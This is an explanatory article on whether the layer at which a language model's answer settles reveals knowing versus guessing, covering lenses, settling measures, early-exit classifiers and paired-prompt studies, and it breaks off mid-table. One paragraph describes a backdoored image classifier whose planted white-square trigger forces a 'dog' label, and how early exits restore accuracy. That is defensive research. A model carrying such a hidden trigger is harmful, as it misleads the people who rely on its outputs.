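# Does the point at which a language model's answer settles show whether it knows or is guessing?

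## What it means for an answer to settle, and for a model to know it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. A program picks the next word from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network computes in a sequence of layers, usually several dozen. Researchers can stop at any layer and check which word the model would produce if the computation ended there. In the early layers that word is often a poor guess. The answer settles at the layer where that word becomes the one the model will produce and stays the same through the remaining layers.

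Language models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, an error most researchers call hallucination. A reader who does not already know the answer cannot tell them apart from the text alone, so many researchers look for a difference inside the network. The point at which an answer settles is one possible sign, and it is attractive because measuring it takes little computation and does not require consulting a reference source. Models that reason in writing before they answer have another kind of settling point, the step in the reasoning after which the answer no longer changes. Researchers locate that step by interrupting the model and telling it to answer immediately. Whether either point distinguishes knowing from guessing depends on what "settled" and "knows" mean, and both words have several meanings.

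### From prompt to next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes component by component. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers.

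Every position in the text has a running state, which starts out as the vector of its token. A layer does not replace this state; it adds something to it. Part of the addition comes from an attention block, which gathers information from earlier positions, so that the state at "is" can take in that the sentence concerns France. The rest comes from a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Researchers often liken it to a memory lookup, in which a pattern in the state triggers stored content. Write $h_\ell$ for the state after layer $\ell$ at the last position of the prompt, and $F_\ell$ for what the layer adds:

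$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

($F_\ell$ also draws on the states at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) After the last layer, $L$, comes the output stage. It rescales the state and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one column per token, which yields one score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function then turns the scores $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

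$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

### Reading the layers in between

Because every layer adds to the same running state, the state halfway up has the same shape as the state at the end, and a researcher can feed it straight into the output stage. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020, in the blog post *interpreting GPT*, under the name logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

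Here Norm is the rescaling that the output stage applies anyway. The formula assumes that all later layers would add nothing. It has no parameters of its own, so it needs no training. Applied to GPT-2 on a passage about GPT-3, it showed the leading prediction changing between layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the intermediate layers favoured "oreceptor" before the model arrived at "oregressive". After "model with 175", they favoured "million", but the final prediction was a comma. The real text had "billion".

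The trick relies on early layers writing information in the same format that the output stage expects. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the format drifts from layer to layer, and that on some models the logit lens gives little sense. Their tuned lens inserts a small correction, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

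$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the resulting probabilities as close as possible to those from the model's last layer. It minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The choice of target matters for the question of knowledge because the tuned lens is fitted to predict the model's output, not the truth. If the model is going to output a falsehood, a good tuned lens will show it early. The lens may even show an answer before the model has worked it out. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays the objection that, on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and show the final answer. An early settling layer under the tuned lens may therefore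 mean only that the answer was predictable from that layer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, instead estimates how a small change in the state would alter the model's outputs. Experiments are needed to determine how well any lens reflects the model's own computation.

### Four ways to measure settling

Two hypothetical models, each with eight layers, are given the prompt "The capital of France is". A lens gives the top-ranked token at each layer. The first model ends on "Paris", and the second, which never learned the fact, ends on "Lyon".

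| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | the | city | Lyon | Paris | Lyon | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Wrong answer | the | Lyon | Lyon | Lyon | Lyon | Lyon | Lyon | Lyon |

Write $v_\ell$ for the top-ranked token at layer $\ell$, so that $v_L$ is the final answer. The first-appearance layer of an answer $a$ is the earliest layer at which it reaches the top:

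$$f(a) = \min\{\ell : v_\ell = a\}$$

"Paris" first appears at layer 4 and the wrong answer, "Lyon", at layer 2. The measure also applies to candidates that are later replaced, such as "Lyon" in the first model, which appears at layer 3. In some studies, the answer only has to be among the top $k$ tokens.

The settling layer is stricter. It is the earliest layer from which the top-ranked token equals the final one and never changes again:

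$$s = \min\{\ell : v_m = v_L \text{ for all } m \geq \ell\}$$

For "Paris" this is layer 6, because "Lyon" comes back at layer 5. For the wrong answer it is layer 2. A flip is any change of the top-ranked token between one layer and the next, and the number of flips is the number of layers $\ell \geq 2$ with $v_\ell \neq v_{\ell-1}$. The right answer takes five flips and the wrong one takes a single flip. Layer agreement, finally, is the share of intermediate layers whose top-ranked token matches the final answer:

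$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\#\{\ell < L : v_\ell = v_L\}}{L-1}$$

Layers 4, 6 and 7 match in the first model, which gives 3/7. In the second, all but layer 1 match, which gives 6/7.

The guess looks more settled than the fact by every one of these measures. The example is contrived, but it is consistent with how transformers work, and it shows that settledness and correctness are separate properties that could be positively correlated, negatively correlated or unrelated.

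The measures are related but not interchangeable. An answer cannot settle before it first appears, so $f(v_L) \leq s$. All layers from $s$ onwards match the final answer, so agreement is at least $(L-s)/(L-1)$, and it is higher whenever the answer appeared, lost its place and returned. For a collection of prompts, the overturn rate is the share of a given layer's top-ranked tokens that differ from the model's final ones. At layer 3 of the two invented models it is one half, since the first model drops "Lyon" and the second keeps it. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) call this measure the "decision flip rate" in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*.

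The settling layer that Hu (2026) defines in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* is the same as the "saturation layer" of *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) and the "prediction depth" of Belrose and colleagues. The "settling depth" that Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* is instead the first layer at which the whole probability distribution comes within a fixed distance of the final one, even if it moves away again afterwards. In the "Paris" sequence, the settling depth could be layer 4, while the settling layer is 6.

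Hu measured six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. The share of generated tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% for Llama-3.1-8B to 85% for gpt-oss-20B, and it exceeded half in five of the six. On a scale from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last, the median token in gpt-oss-20B settled at 0.87, while "Paris" would score 0.71 and "Lyon" 0.14. Hu counted every token of free-running text, including punctuation, so these figures don't describe factual answers specifically. They do show that late settling is common and that its frequency varies widely between models, so a settling layer is hard to interpret without comparing it with others from the same model.

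### What lies behind a right or wrong answer

"Knowing" and "guessing" cover at least five states, which differ in what the model has stored and in whether its answer is right.

| State | What the model has stored | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact | the fact | right |
| Lucky guess | nothing on the point | right |
| Failed recall | the fact | wrong |
| Confabulation | nothing on the point | wrong |
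| Learned falsehood | a false claim | wrong |

A confabulation is a specific, fluent answer with no stored fact behind it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for the birthday of the paper's first author and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. They attribute confabulation partly to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains.

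A lucky guess arises in the same way as a confabulation and differs only in being correct. How common lucky guesses are depends on the question. For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so a guess is rarely correct. On a true-or-false question, a model that has stored nothing about the answer is right half the time.

Learned falsehoods come from the training text, which contains errors and conspiracy theories that a model can reproduce. Kalai and colleagues list this under "garbage in, garbage out" and add that later training removes some of it. Internally, such an answer may well be successful recall of a false claim that the model stored during training.

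Failed recall is perhaps the least intuitive of the five, because the model holds the answer but still gives a wrong one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts that it stored but cannot reach from the question at hand (lost keys). To measure this, the researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and asked 13 models ten questions about each, with eight responses per question. The grade of a question, $g(q)$, is the share of correct responses among those that are clearly correct or incorrect.

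A model *encodes* a fact, in their definition, if $g(q) > 0.5$ on at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing name. It *knows* the fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ on all four plain questions, two of which ask for the place given the band and two for the band given the place. One success is enough to show that the model has stored the fact, but knowing it requires success across different wordings and in both directions. The team tested encoding without letting the models reason in writing first, and tested knowledge both with and without such reasoning. Together, the results give five profiles for a fact: never encoded; encoded but not recalled; recalled directly; recalled only after written reasoning; and, rarely, worked out without having been encoded.

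GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, among the strongest models when the study appeared in February 2026, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them without written reasoning and 11 to 12% with it. Recall was worse for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but among encoded facts it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones. Failing one question out of four is enough to disqualify a fact, so these figures overstate how often a model gets any single question wrong. The encoding test may also credit a model with facts it never stored, because a hundred words of context might let it infer the name. The researchers reduced this risk, but did not remove it, by choosing names that the passage does not give away.

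Larger models fail to encode fewer facts. In Google's Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the model with one billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Reading intermediate layers requires access to a model's internals, so in practice researchers must use open models, many of them small. Many of the small models' wrong answers will involve facts they never encoded, while the largest commercial models mostly fail to recall facts they did encode. A settling pattern found in one group therefore may not hold in the other.

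### What correctness labels can and cannot separate

Most experiments on settling label each answer right or wrong and compare the two groups. These labels don't separate cases where the model had stored the fact from cases where it hadn't, which is the distinction that matters most here. The right answers include lucky guesses as well as recalled facts, and the wrong answers include failures to recall a stored fact as well as confabulations and learned falsehoods.

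Rephrasing a question recovers part of the distinction. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with varying instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they classed the error as a "semantic illusion", which here means failed recall. (The term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark say two, although they know it was Noah.) If no version produced the right answer and the model never expressed doubt, they classed the error as confabulation. Trying more paraphrases can change a confabulation to a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the count of confabulations is an upper limit on the answers the model cannot produce.

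Their rule may count a lucky guess as knowledge, because it requires only one success among many attempts. One model answered the median question in the failed-recall class correctly on only 17% of paraphrases, and another on 13%. If a model guessed among twenty equally plausible cities, thirty independent guesses would include the right one 79% of the time. Answers to paraphrases of one question are far from independent, so the real risk is smaller, but it grows as the list of plausible answers shrinks. The majority threshold that Calderon and colleagues use guards better against lucky guesses. Neither test distinguishes learned falsehoods from confabulations, because both kinds of answer stay wrong under every wording.

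In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) took questions that the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered correctly and measured how far its internal state, just before the answer, moved when they changed the wording, format, context or language. On held-out variants of these questions, the model was right 83.8% of the time where the state had been stable and 66.3% where it had not. Some correct answers evidently rest on weaker support than others. But 66.3% is still far above chance for open questions, so most of the correct answers in the unstable group cannot have been lucky guesses.

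Another kind of error doesn't fit any row of the table. A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago" because the two names often occur together in its training text. It has learned a real association but applied it to the wrong relation. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, identified such errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as "associated" if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 wrong answers met this criterion. The model produced these errors through much the same internal process as correct recall, but made little use of the subject's name in the remaining 7,381.

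### Two opposite expectations

There are good reasons to expect knowledge to settle early, and good reasons to expect guesses to.

The argument that early settling is a sign of knowledge starts from how difficult an input is. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) argues from results on image classifiers that a deep network has in effect made its prediction after a few layers when the input is easy, and uses more layers when it is hard. A fact that appears a thousand times in the training text should be easy in this sense. Belrose and colleagues tested the idea on a language model, Pythia 12B, an open model with 143 evenly spaced training snapshots available. For each test question, they compared the layer at which the answer settled with the point in training after which the answer stopped changing. Questions whose answers were fixed early in training also tended to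 settle in earlier layers, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 on the eleven tasks they report. Neither measure takes into account whether the answer was right, so a misconception that the model picked up early would also count as easy.

The opposite case, that a known answer settles later than a guess, is based on how transformers retrieve facts. In the account that Cheang and colleagues adopt from earlier work, the early layers build up a description of the subject, attention in the middle layers carries it to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the requested attribute. An answer retrieved this way cannot settle until these steps are complete, whereas a guess based on which words are common, or which city usually appears in such sentences, can settle earlier. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that the top-ranked tokens in early layers are usually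 the language's most common words.

Two findings seem to support this second view, but both should be interpreted cautiously. Chen and colleagues measured the share of tokens in each response for which the model's prediction came close to its final distribution only in the last 15% of layers. Responses with a larger share of these tokens were more often correct, with an average correlation of 0.69 across eight model settings and four sets of competition mathematics and science problems. They interpreted early settling as a sign of less thinking. But they computed each correlation from only five groups of responses, which smooths out most of the variation between responses. Their problems also involved multi-step calculation, which differs from recalling a fact such as where a band first played.

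*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) traced 73 cases in which a model that answers questions about sound clips was right when it heard the clip and wrong when it got a written caption instead. The wrong concept typically took over at 12% of the model's depth and was never revised. Correct answers first emerge at roughly the same depth, so settling early does not by itself show that the model is guessing.

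Both expectations could hold at once. Answers about famous facts might settle early because they are easy, confabulated answers might settle early because they involve no retrieval, and answers about obscure facts that the model recalls with difficulty might settle last. Early settling could then mean either knowing or guessing, so no single cut-off layer would separate the two.

To compare these expectations on real data, researchers mostly use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three right answers settle at layers 3, 5 and 6, and two wrong ones at layers 2 and 4. The right answer settles later in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer,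 so late settling as a sign of correctness has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83, and early settling has 1/6, or 0.17. On real data, the AUROC for early settling should be above 0.5 if knowledge settles early and below 0.5 if guesses do.

An AUROC can mislead when its labels group different kinds of error together. Cheang and colleagues tested existing detectors, which use internal states or output confidence to spot errors, on a Llama model. The detectors separated associated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69, and unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. An experiment that pools all wrong answers reports the average of the two, weighted by the number of each kind of error. With the proportions found in Llama-3-8B, a detector that scored 0.6 on associated errors and 0.9 on the others would score 0.85 overall, despite doing little better than chance on errors like "Chicago".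 Associated errors were more common on well-known subjects, making up 14% of the answers about the most popular people and things in the test and 1% of those about the least popular.

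## Image classifiers with exits at several depths

The expectation that a reliable answer settles early grew out of attempts to save computation. An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "bird". An ordinary one runs all its layers on every picture, even easy ones. Around 2015, researchers in computer vision began attaching small extra classifiers partway through the network so that it could stop as soon as one of them gave a good enough answer, a technique called early exit. BranchyNet, an early example, stopped once an extra classifier concentrated its probability on few enough classes. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes how early exit spread from computer vision to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

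Stopping early is safe only if the remaining layers would not have improved the answer. To find out how often that is true, researchers had to record a network's answer at each depth.

### Six exits in one network

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, recorded predictions at several depths in four standard architectures (VGG-16, ResNet-56, Wide ResNet and MobileNet). They used three image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. In each network, they attached internal classifiers to the layers closest to 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of the total computation. Each classifier shrinks its layer's output by pooling neighbouring values, then applies a single matrix to turn the result into class probabilities. The researchers kept the classifiers this simple so that each prediction would reflect what the layer had already computed.

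The exits can be trained in two ways. The first is to freeze a trained network and train only the exits, which leaves the network's own answers unchanged. The second is to train the network and its exits together from scratch, which usually makes both more accurate. Both methods train the exits on the true labels, whereas the tuned lens learns to predict the model's own output. Agreement between exits is therefore somewhat better evidence that an answer is right than agreement under the tuned lens.

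Kaya and colleagues say that a network "overthinks" an image if any internal classifier gets it right. Their main example is a trained VGG-16 with 59% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. The first exit classified 24% of test images correctly, and the later exits added 15, 14, 6, 8 and 4%. Only 4% of the images needed the whole network to be classified correctly, and 25% were never classified correctly. If the network could stop at the first correct exit, it would save 43% of its computation. This wasteful effect of overthinking was larger on easier tasks. On CIFAR-10, 95% of images did not need the full depth, compared with 69% on Tiny ImageNet.

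The destructive effect is more relevant to knowledge. On 16% of the test images, at least one exit was right but the final answer was wrong. These images make up 39% of the network's errors, and across all the networks and datasets the share reached about half. They include 46 images that only the first exit got right, such as a banana with its top peeled, which the full network classified as ice cream. The researchers suggest that the early layers respond to the overall shape and the later layers to misleading detail.

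Requiring only one correct exit is a lenient criterion, though. Six independent random guesses among ten classes would include the right one 47% of the time, so a share of one half on CIFAR-10 would not be impressive. The proper baseline is hard to state because real exits are neither random nor independent. Among the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the same guesses would succeed only 3% of the time, so the 39% there does indicate that the network had found some information about the right class and then lost it. The lost answers usually did not look settled, since the exits gave them an average probability of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions. These results do not show whether language models lose right answers in the same way.

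A clearer case of late damage came from a network with a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The rule here was to classify any picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. At the fourth exit, the network still classified 87% of such pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 76% at the fifth exit, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the end. Stopping at the first exit with a probability above 0.8 brought accuracy back to 84%.

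### The confusion score

If the exits disagree on images that the network gets wrong, their disagreement could serve as a warning. Write $p_i(x)$ for the list of class probabilities at exit $i$ and $p_{\text{final}}(x)$ for the list at the end. The confusion score adds up the distances between them:

$$C(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \lVert p_{\text{final}}(x) - p_i(x) \rVert_1$$

The $L_1$ distance is the sum, over all classes, of the absolute difference between the exit's probability and the final classifier's. If an exit gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the final classifier gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1. Each distance is at most 2, so the sum for six exits lies between 0 and 12. Kaya and colleagues then subtract the average sum on the training images and divide by the standard deviation, so a score of 0 means average confusion and 1 means one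 standard deviation above average.

For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the normalized confusion score averaged −0.29 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. Confidence, the probability the network gave its final answer, averaged 0.93 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. Of the 4,135 errors, 228 (5.5%) had lower confusion than the average correct prediction, while 980 (24%) had higher confidence than the average correct prediction, so confusion missed fewer errors. This comparison doesn't count false alarms, the correct predictions on which the exits disagreed, so it can't be converted into an AUROC.

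Unlike a settling layer, the score ignores the order of the exits, so one that disagrees counts the same at 15% of the computation as at 90%. The score is closer to layer agreement, but it compares probabilities instead of checking only whether answers match. Researchers have since used layer agreement to score language models' answers too. Both measures miss errors on which every exit agrees, because these produce almost no confusion.

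### Prediction depth

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* measures settling directly, without training any exits. After each chosen layer, the researchers store the network's internal state for every training image. To classify a new image at that layer, they use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the 30 training images with the most similar states and takes their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every label matches the network's final answer. This is the same as the settling layer, but with these labels in place of a lens. An image has depth 0 if the raw pixels already give the final answer and no later layer disagrees. The researchers trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four image datasets, leaving out a different random tenth of the images each time, so each image was in the training set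 for some networks and new to others.

New images that settled in early layers were classified correctly more often, and more consistently. In one test, the researchers measured the depth at which each image settled in one network and compared it with the predictions of 24 others that differed only in their random starting point. The earlier an image settled in the first network, the more the other 24 agreed on its class. Even when most networks misclassified an early-settling image, they tended to make the same mistake. Early settling therefore most directly predicts that another network of the same kind would give the same answer, which on these datasets is usually correct.

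Images that settled in early layers were also, on average, those whose predictions had stopped changing early in training. In one test, the researchers gave random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The network at first still classified these images by their original labels, and only later in training memorized the false ones. The layers of the finished network followed the same order, with the original label ahead in the middle layers and the false one overtaking it near the end. The false labels settled late because they went against the pattern in the other images, so a false claim that fits the usual pattern might well settle early.

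The depth at which an answer settles depends on how the network was trained as well as on the image. The researchers trained a VGG16 network to distinguish horses from deer, using very small, smooth training steps and a loss that stops rewarding confidence once an answer is right. The nearest-neighbour classifiers could then group the training images by class only in the last layers. Accuracy also fell from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the two networks differ in more than where their answers settle. Still, the result is a reason not to compare raw depths between models.

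### Images that settle early and wrong

Comparing an image's depth when it is new with its depth when it was in the training set gives four extreme types.

| Depth when new | Depth in training | Type | Usual outcome when new |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | early | easy | right |
| early | late | looks like a different class | wrong |
| late | early | ambiguous unless the label is given | often wrong |
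| late | late | ambiguous | varies between networks |

The second type makes it harder to use depth as a sign of reliability. It includes mislabelled images and birds flying against a blue sky, which the networks classify as aeroplanes. The states of these images change through the layers much as those of easy images do, and only their depth in training, where the correct label is available, distinguishes the two. A user with a new image doesn't have the correct label, so only the depth in the first column is available.

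For the 100 clearest examples of the third type, the final answer was right 25% of the time, while the nearest-neighbour answer at the fourth layer was right 98% of the time. The researchers chose these examples by comparing both depths, so this gain is not available for an image whose label nobody knows.

In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) looked at individual CIFAR-10 images and found more cases of the second type. Their network classified a truck without a cabin as a ship at a very early layer. It also classified an aeroplane seen directly from the side as a ship, probably because most of the similar aeroplanes in its training set appeared at an angle. By contrast, the network settled early and correctly on some images that people find hard to identify, because the training set contained almost identical pictures.

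Early errors can also be systematic. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, trained a network on ten Japanese characters with a white patch added to each image in a position that revealed the class. The average prediction depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06. On images without the patch, the network scored about 8%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing, while a network trained without patches scored about 98%. The network trained with patches had learned a shortcut, a feature that matches the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

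A shortcut does this damage only if it is easier than the real task. In another experiment, the researchers stacked two pictures so that the top one always indicated the class of the bottom one. When the top picture was a handwritten digit and the bottom one a coat or dress, the network learned the digit, and its accuracy fell to 51% when they blanked it out. When the top picture was an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify, accuracy without it stayed at 99%.

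The same thing happens in medical images. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so X-rays of patients with the condition often show the drain. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs and found that a suspicious number of images settled in its first layers, where the network was responding to drains and other irrelevant marks. Its AUROC was 0.94 when the patients with the condition had a drain and 0.74 when they did not. Images settled at an average depth of 53 with drains and 75 without. Even radiologists find a collapsed lung difficult to spot, so early settling on such a task should raise suspicion.

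Early layers only partly explain reliance on shortcuts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts are spread across layers, with earlier blocks of layers mostly encoding the misleading feature and later ones losing the features that matter. Answering "Chicago" for Barack Obama's birthplace seems to be a similar error, since it also relies on a real association that answers the wrong question.

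### Waiting for several layers to agree

Prediction depth can be known only after the last layer has run, so a program that stops early has to rely on the layers it has already run. Most such programs use the confidence of the current exit, which is risky because early layers can be overconfident. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) gives an example in which a network with a confidence threshold of 0.75 stops at layer 5 with a wrong answer.

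Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, instead wait for layers to agree. A classifier after each layer makes a prediction $v_i$, and a counter records how long it has stayed the same:

$$\text{cnt}_i = \begin{cases} \text{cnt}_{i-1} + 1 & \text{if } v_i = v_{i-1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The computation stops when the counter reaches a chosen number $t$, the patience. If we apply this rule with $t = 3$ to the two invented models of the previous section, the model that answers "Lyon" stops at layer 5. The model that answers "Paris" never keeps the same token long enough to stop early and runs to the end, so the rule saves computation only on the wrong answer.

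On real tasks it did better than that. With a patience of 6, a 12-layer model called ALBERT ran 1.57 times as fast, and its average score on a set of language-understanding tests rose from 84.4 to 85.1. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56's accuracy rose from 91.8 to 92.0%, and it ran 1.26 times as fast. But BERT became slightly less accurate, falling from 84.5 to 83.6% on the largest task. The researchers suspect this is because BERT's middle layers had never been connected to an output during its original training.

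They also prove that patience improves accuracy on two-class problems under certain conditions. If each of $n$ internal classifiers has error rate $q$ and the final one has error rate $p$, the rule helps when

$$n - t < \left(\frac{1}{2q}\right)^t \frac{p}{q} - p$$

With $n = 12$, $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.1$, a patience of 4 is enough. The proof multiplies the error rates of successive classifiers, which treats their mistakes as independent. In a real network each layer builds on the one before, so an early mistake tends to persist. Seven matching answers are therefore much weaker evidence than seven matching answers from independent classifiers. In the researchers' simulation, which also gave every layer the same accuracy, the best patience was around 3, but on real data it was 6 or 7. They note that with too little patience, a run of matching answers can occur by accident before the prediction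 is stable.

Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, trained small networks to predict when an image classifier should stop. On a ResNet-34 with Tiny ImageNet images, the current exit's confidence alone gave an average AUROC of 0.73. Using its five highest probabilities raised this to 0.77, and adding the corresponding probabilities from all earlier exits raised it to 0.78, so the earlier exits added almost nothing. But they counted stopping as right if the current answer was correct or if no later exit would be correct either, so their target grouped images the classifier had got right with images it would not get right at that exit or any later one. The earlier exits might be more useful for separating those two groups.

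### What carries over to language models

Three features of these experiments make early settling look more reliable than it may be in a language model that answers open questions.

At every depth, an image classifier chooses from the same fixed list of ten or 200 classes, so even its first exit gives an answer of the right kind. An early layer of a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and often gives the highest score to a common word that could not be an answer. Researchers can give a language model a short list too. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) restricts the vocabulary at each layer to the task's possible labels, and Belrose and colleagues used multiple-choice tests when they adapted prediction depth to Pythia 12B. But a short list makes both lucky guesses and chance agreement between layers more common.

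The depth at which an answer appears to settle also depends on how each layer is read. Belrose and colleagues measured this depth with both the tuned lens and the untrained logit lens. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation between depth and time of learning was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. On another test, QNLI, it was 0.41 and −0.10. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of eleven tasks, but on these two, early settling went with early learning only when depth was measured with the tuned lens. A newer method in *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) passes each state through the later layers before reading it. In one worked example, it showed the final token from layer 16 on, while the Jacobian lens showed it from layer 20 and the logit lens from layer 24.

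Without trained exits, recent language models leave little room to stop early. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, let models stop once a layer's scores were close enough to the final ones, which requires knowing the final scores in advance. Even with that advantage and a loss of up to about five points of accuracy, Llama2-7B could skip only 4.7% of its layers on a general-knowledge test, and the newer Llama3-8B only 0.2%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B could skip the most, at 7.3%. Hu found that most of this model's tokens settle in the last quarter of its layers. The two results seem to conflict, probably because the studies measured different things. Wei and colleagues found that the model's overall scores resemble the final ones from early on, while small differences keep reordering the leading candidates, and a settling layer takes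 into account every change in the top candidate, however narrow the margin.

The last feature is familiarity. In most of these experiments, the test images came from the same collection as the training images. When they came from elsewhere, early settling was no longer a good sign, as with the missing white patch. Questions about obscure facts are unfamiliar in another way. A photograph of a truck contains the evidence needed to classify it, which more layers may extract, but a question about where a little-known band first played does not contain the answer, and no layer can supply it if the model never stored it. Kubaty and colleagues call an image "futile" if no exit classifies it correctly, and a question that leads to confabulation is futile in this sense. If such questions behave like ambiguous images, their answers should settle late, but if a model answers them from their form alone,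 much as the image networks answered from a white patch, the invented answers should settle early.

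## The same fact recalled and missed under different wordings

Right and wrong answers usually come from different questions. They may settle at different layers because the model failed to recall a fact, or only because the questions it gets wrong concern less famous people or need longer answers. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this problem by keeping the fact the same. The researchers searched for facts that a language model states correctly under one wording and misses under another, and traced both answers through the layers.

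The study counts an error only if another wording of the same question produced the right answer, so these errors are meant to be failures to recall something the model had stored. The study doesn't test questions whose answers the model never stored, which lead to confabulation.

### One fact, several prompts

The facts come from CounterFact, a collection of triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Isaac Barrow, field of work, mathematics). For each relation, the researchers usually wrote three or four wordings that stop just before the answer, which gave them more than 30,000 prompts. They tried to give each prompt only one sensible continuation. For instance, they wrote "plays in the position of" instead of "plays as", which could lead to many things besides a position on the field.

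The researchers gave the prompts to Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from 2023 with 32 layers, and took its most probable next token at each step. They counted an output as correct if the right answer appeared within its first ten tokens. They dropped correct outputs that contained a negation or looked like a list of options.

One correct answer is enough to count a fact as known, as in the paraphrase test of Kim, Gal and colleagues, so a lucky guess can pass, especially for relations with few possible answers, such as continents or sports. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how much the criterion matters. They rephrased each question in the SimpleQuestions set eight times and kept the versions that preserved its meaning. The open model Qwen3-8B answered at least one version correctly for 38% of the questions, but every version for only 6%. The facts that Jiang and colleagues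 could pair up meet the first criterion but not the second. The model recalls these facts unreliably, so even its right answers may have weaker support than typical right answers.

For each pair of prompts, the researchers tracked the probability of three tokens across layers, reading the state at the last position of each prompt.

| Curve | Prompt | Token followed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | the wording that works | first token of the right answer |
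| Failed | the wording that fails | first token of the right answer |
| Hallucinated | the wording that fails | first token of the wrong output |

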